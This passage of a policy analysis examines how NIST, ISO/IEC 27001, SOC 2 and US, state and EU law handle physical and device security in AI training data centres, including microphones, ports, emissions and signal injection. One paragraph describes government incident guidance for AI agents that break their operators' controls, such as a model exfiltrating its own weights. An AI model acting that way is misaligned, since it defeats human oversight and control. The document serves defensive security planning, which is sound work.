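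In the meantime, operators can turn to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft revision released in September and open for comment until 30 November. It covers building automation, physical access control and environmental monitoring, which include many of the devices that SP 800-239 omits. The guide is for industries as varied as water treatment and freight rail, and NIST's announcement does not mention AI data centres. It should help an operator secure a coolant controller against hackers, but not decide whether a room with model weights should contain a particular sensor at all.

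NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have also published US government advice on models that escape their controls. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the agencies' current term for AI. It covers incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. A model that exfiltrated its own weights would fit that description. The ten practices range from technical controls and monitoring to shutting the agent down and notifying the government. All are voluntary, and none of their headings mentions physical devices.

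### How existing standards fit AI training

In February 2026, five months before the NIST draft, the Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre training frontier models. The standards included three general NIST publications (the Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53 and SP 800-171), NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 criteria for auditing service companies, and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The Foundation concluded that these standards "were not designed to secure the AI training context", although many of their controls remain essential.

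General standards leave gaps partly because they are designed for networks where the most important traffic crosses the edge and a firewall can inspect it. During AI training, enormous amounts of data move between accelerators inside the network, too fast for ordinary inspection to be practical. Dividing the network into segments is also less effective in this setting.

The Foundation also found that the usual standards give too little guidance on management networks for AI training. Another gap concerns checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training so that work can resume after a failure. Anyone who steals a checkpoint has a portable copy of the model.

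The Foundation found that current data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions outside classified environments. This finding is about documents, so it doesn't show how much AI servers leak or whether anyone intercepts their emissions. But it suggests that a developer could follow the usual standards carefully and never measure its servers' emissions.

The Foundation considered only data centres that a single company owns and uses. Many developers rent space in shared buildings, and Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that American and Chinese companies sometimes lease space in the same one. An attacker there could walk in and plant a spying device near the target's equipment. Shah and Feldman present this as a danger, not as something known to have happened to an AI company. Guo and Tomlinson discuss shared data centres, but mostly the risks of sharing computers and networks.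 Neither the Foundation nor Guo and Tomlinson closely examines the threat from a neighbour with its own servers a few metres away.

### Four controls that apply to devices

SP 800-53, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, covers devices more fully than the NIST draft. NIST publishes three baselines, or starting sets of these controls, for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high harm. The high baseline contains 370 controls and enhancements (additions that strengthen a basic control), according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*.

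Four controls in the catalogue bear directly on peripheral devices. NIST's companion volume on baselines, SP 800-53B, selects only one of them.

| Control | What it requires | Baselines that include it |
|---|---|---|
| SC-15, collaborative computing devices | Nobody may switch on conferencing equipment, cameras or microphones remotely, except where the organisation allows it. People in the room must be able to tell when a device is in use. | Low, moderate and high |
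| SC-41, ports and input/output devices | The organisation disables or removes the ports and devices it has chosen, on the systems it has chosen. | None |
| SC-42, sensors | The organisation bans devices with certain sensors from certain places, or bans switching those sensors on remotely. Users must be able to tell when a sensor is in use. | None |
| PE-19, information leakage | The organisation protects the system against leaks through electromagnetic emissions. | None |

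SC-15 addresses the danger that the Crestron flaws revealed, but it allows the microphone to stay in the room, and an attacker who has taken over a device may be able to keep its warning light off. An enhancement to SC-15 requires removing such equipment from secure work areas, much as the SL5 draft does, but none of the baselines includes that enhancement.

SC-41 mainly defends against people who copy files onto portable drives or bring in malicious software. NIST considers physically removing a port stronger than disabling it in software. The recorder planted at OpenAI was plugged into a television's USB port, presumably for power, so the control might also have made planting it slightly harder. But OpenAI would first have had to count the television as part of a system, and a recorder can run on a battery.

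SC-42 is worded broadly enough that a developer could use it to ban every microphone from a server hall. But NIST's explanation of the control is about phones and tablets, and its examples are microphones, cameras, satellite positioning and motion sensors. A reader might not think of a leak detector or a thermometer on a circuit board.

PE-19 is a single sentence with one enhancement, which requires organisations to follow national emissions policies based on the information's sensitivity or classification. A private developer's weights normally have no government classification, so the developer has to decide how much protection the weights need. This fits the Foundation's finding that emissions controls are rare outside classified settings.

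None of the four controls deals with signal injection. SC-15 and SC-42 govern who may switch a microphone on, but the ultrasound and laser attacks worked on microphones that their owners had already turned on. PE-19 covers signals that equipment emits, so any protection it gives against outside interference would be incidental.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2

Customers often ask data centres for evidence of ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2. Both focus on whether an organisation manages its risks systematically and leave it a lot of freedom over the details.

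To obtain an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, an organisation assesses its risks, chooses measures and compares them with a list of 93 controls, 14 of which are physical. It must justify any control it leaves out. The companion guide, ISO/IEC 27002, advises organisations to keep unauthorised cameras and recorders out of secure areas, and to protect equipment that handles confidential information against electromagnetic leakage. This advice is not limited to classified settings, but it is only guidance. An auditor would have little reason to demand a shielded rack if the organisation itself had rated the risk as low.

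In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls against a set of criteria. Some reports describe the controls on a single date, while others test whether they worked over several months. The criteria include restricting physical access to places such as data centres, but the company designs its own controls. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 SC-41*, a guide for compliance staff, matches NIST's control on ports to four SOC 2 criteria. These include one on general technology controls and one on logical access (access through accounts and software), both of which are much broader than an instruction to remove a USB port.

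A landlord could therefore meet both standards and still let technicians carry phones through the server hall. Someone who wants to know how the landlord handles microphones or emissions has to read the detailed documents behind the certificate or ask the landlord.

### What the law requires

No federal law appears to place a general duty on private developers to protect their model weights. The nearest thing is an incentive in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets a company sue over stolen secrets only if it took reasonable measures to keep them secret. A court could consider how the company handled cameras and visitors, but only after a theft.

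State laws address model weights more directly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they use cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The Act does not prescribe particular measures or mention sensors, but developers must follow the plans they publish, so a published promise to keep microphones out of server halls would be binding. Illinois's governor signed the AI Safety Measures Act in July 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so no regulator or court has yet applied it to a developer's security.

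The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give adequate cybersecurity protection to the model and its "physical infrastructure". That must include the data centre, although the Act does not list any devices.

Some US rules address physical security or particular equipment, but for other purposes. The Federal Data Center Enhancement Act mandates minimum requirements for new data centres, including protection against physical intrusion, as the Heritage Foundation's *Congress Should Stop Researching Data Center Threats and Start Protecting Them* describes. The Act applies to federal data centres, not those of private developers. The Federal Communications Commission restricts some foreign-made equipment, including certain Chinese brands of security camera. These restrictions may keep out devices with hidden weaknesses, but a microphone from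 an approved supplier can respond to ultrasound just as well as one from a restricted supplier.

Data centres might also gain the status of critical infrastructure, the federal category for sectors such as energy and water. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports on a proposal to give the AI sector this status, with CISA as the lead agency. The change would give the industry access to federal services and resources, but would not by itself require developers to protect anything. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for at least $2 billion in additional spending on cyber and physical defences by 2030. It focuses mainly on power cuts or attacks that could interrupt services the country depends on, and defences built for that purpose might do little against covert theft of model weights.

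Contracts may matter more than any of these laws. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that NIST's publications are voluntary for private companies but often end up in government contracts. SP 800-53 did, and SP 800-239 could too. A developer that sells to the government might then have to comply with the final version. But if NIST keeps the present scope, even a binding version would not cover the building.

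### Can tailoring fill the gap?

NIST has a fair reply to much of this criticism. It expects organisations to tailor a baseline, adding and removing controls according to their own risks. A university that runs weather models doesn't need shielded racks, and a standard that required them would waste money. An AI developer can already add SC-41, SC-42 and PE-19.

The catalogue also helps a developer that wants to go further. One enhancement recommends moving non-essential functions, such as printing, away from critical systems because they give attackers more targets. The purchasing control, SA-4, requires organisations to write security requirements into their contracts, and a developer could use it to order monitors without microphones.

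This reply answers the complaint that general standards have no suitable rules for microphones, ports and emissions. It works less well for signal injection, because the catalogue has no control for a developer to select. The developer could write its own, but it would first need to know about the problem, which manufacturers' data sheets rarely mention.

Tailoring also lets the organisation that pays for the controls decide what they cover. SC-15, SC-41 and SC-42 contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as which ports to remove or which rooms to protect. An assessor then checks whether the organisation has done what it specified, as with CM-8.

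The Foundation identifies emissions as a gap, but it advises developers to start from the high baseline and add controls for accelerator and management networks. A developer that followed this advice would still have no control on emissions.

An overlay can reduce this freedom by making these choices for a whole class of data centres. The SL5 draft does so for the few sites that need the strictest protection. Guo and Tomlinson plan to draw on NIST's existing overlay for supercomputers when they develop guidelines for AI, and could do the same for ordinary AI data centres. Requiring SC-41 and SC-42 in any room that holds weights would cost little. NIST would have to decide which models justify the cost of shielding before requiring PE-19.
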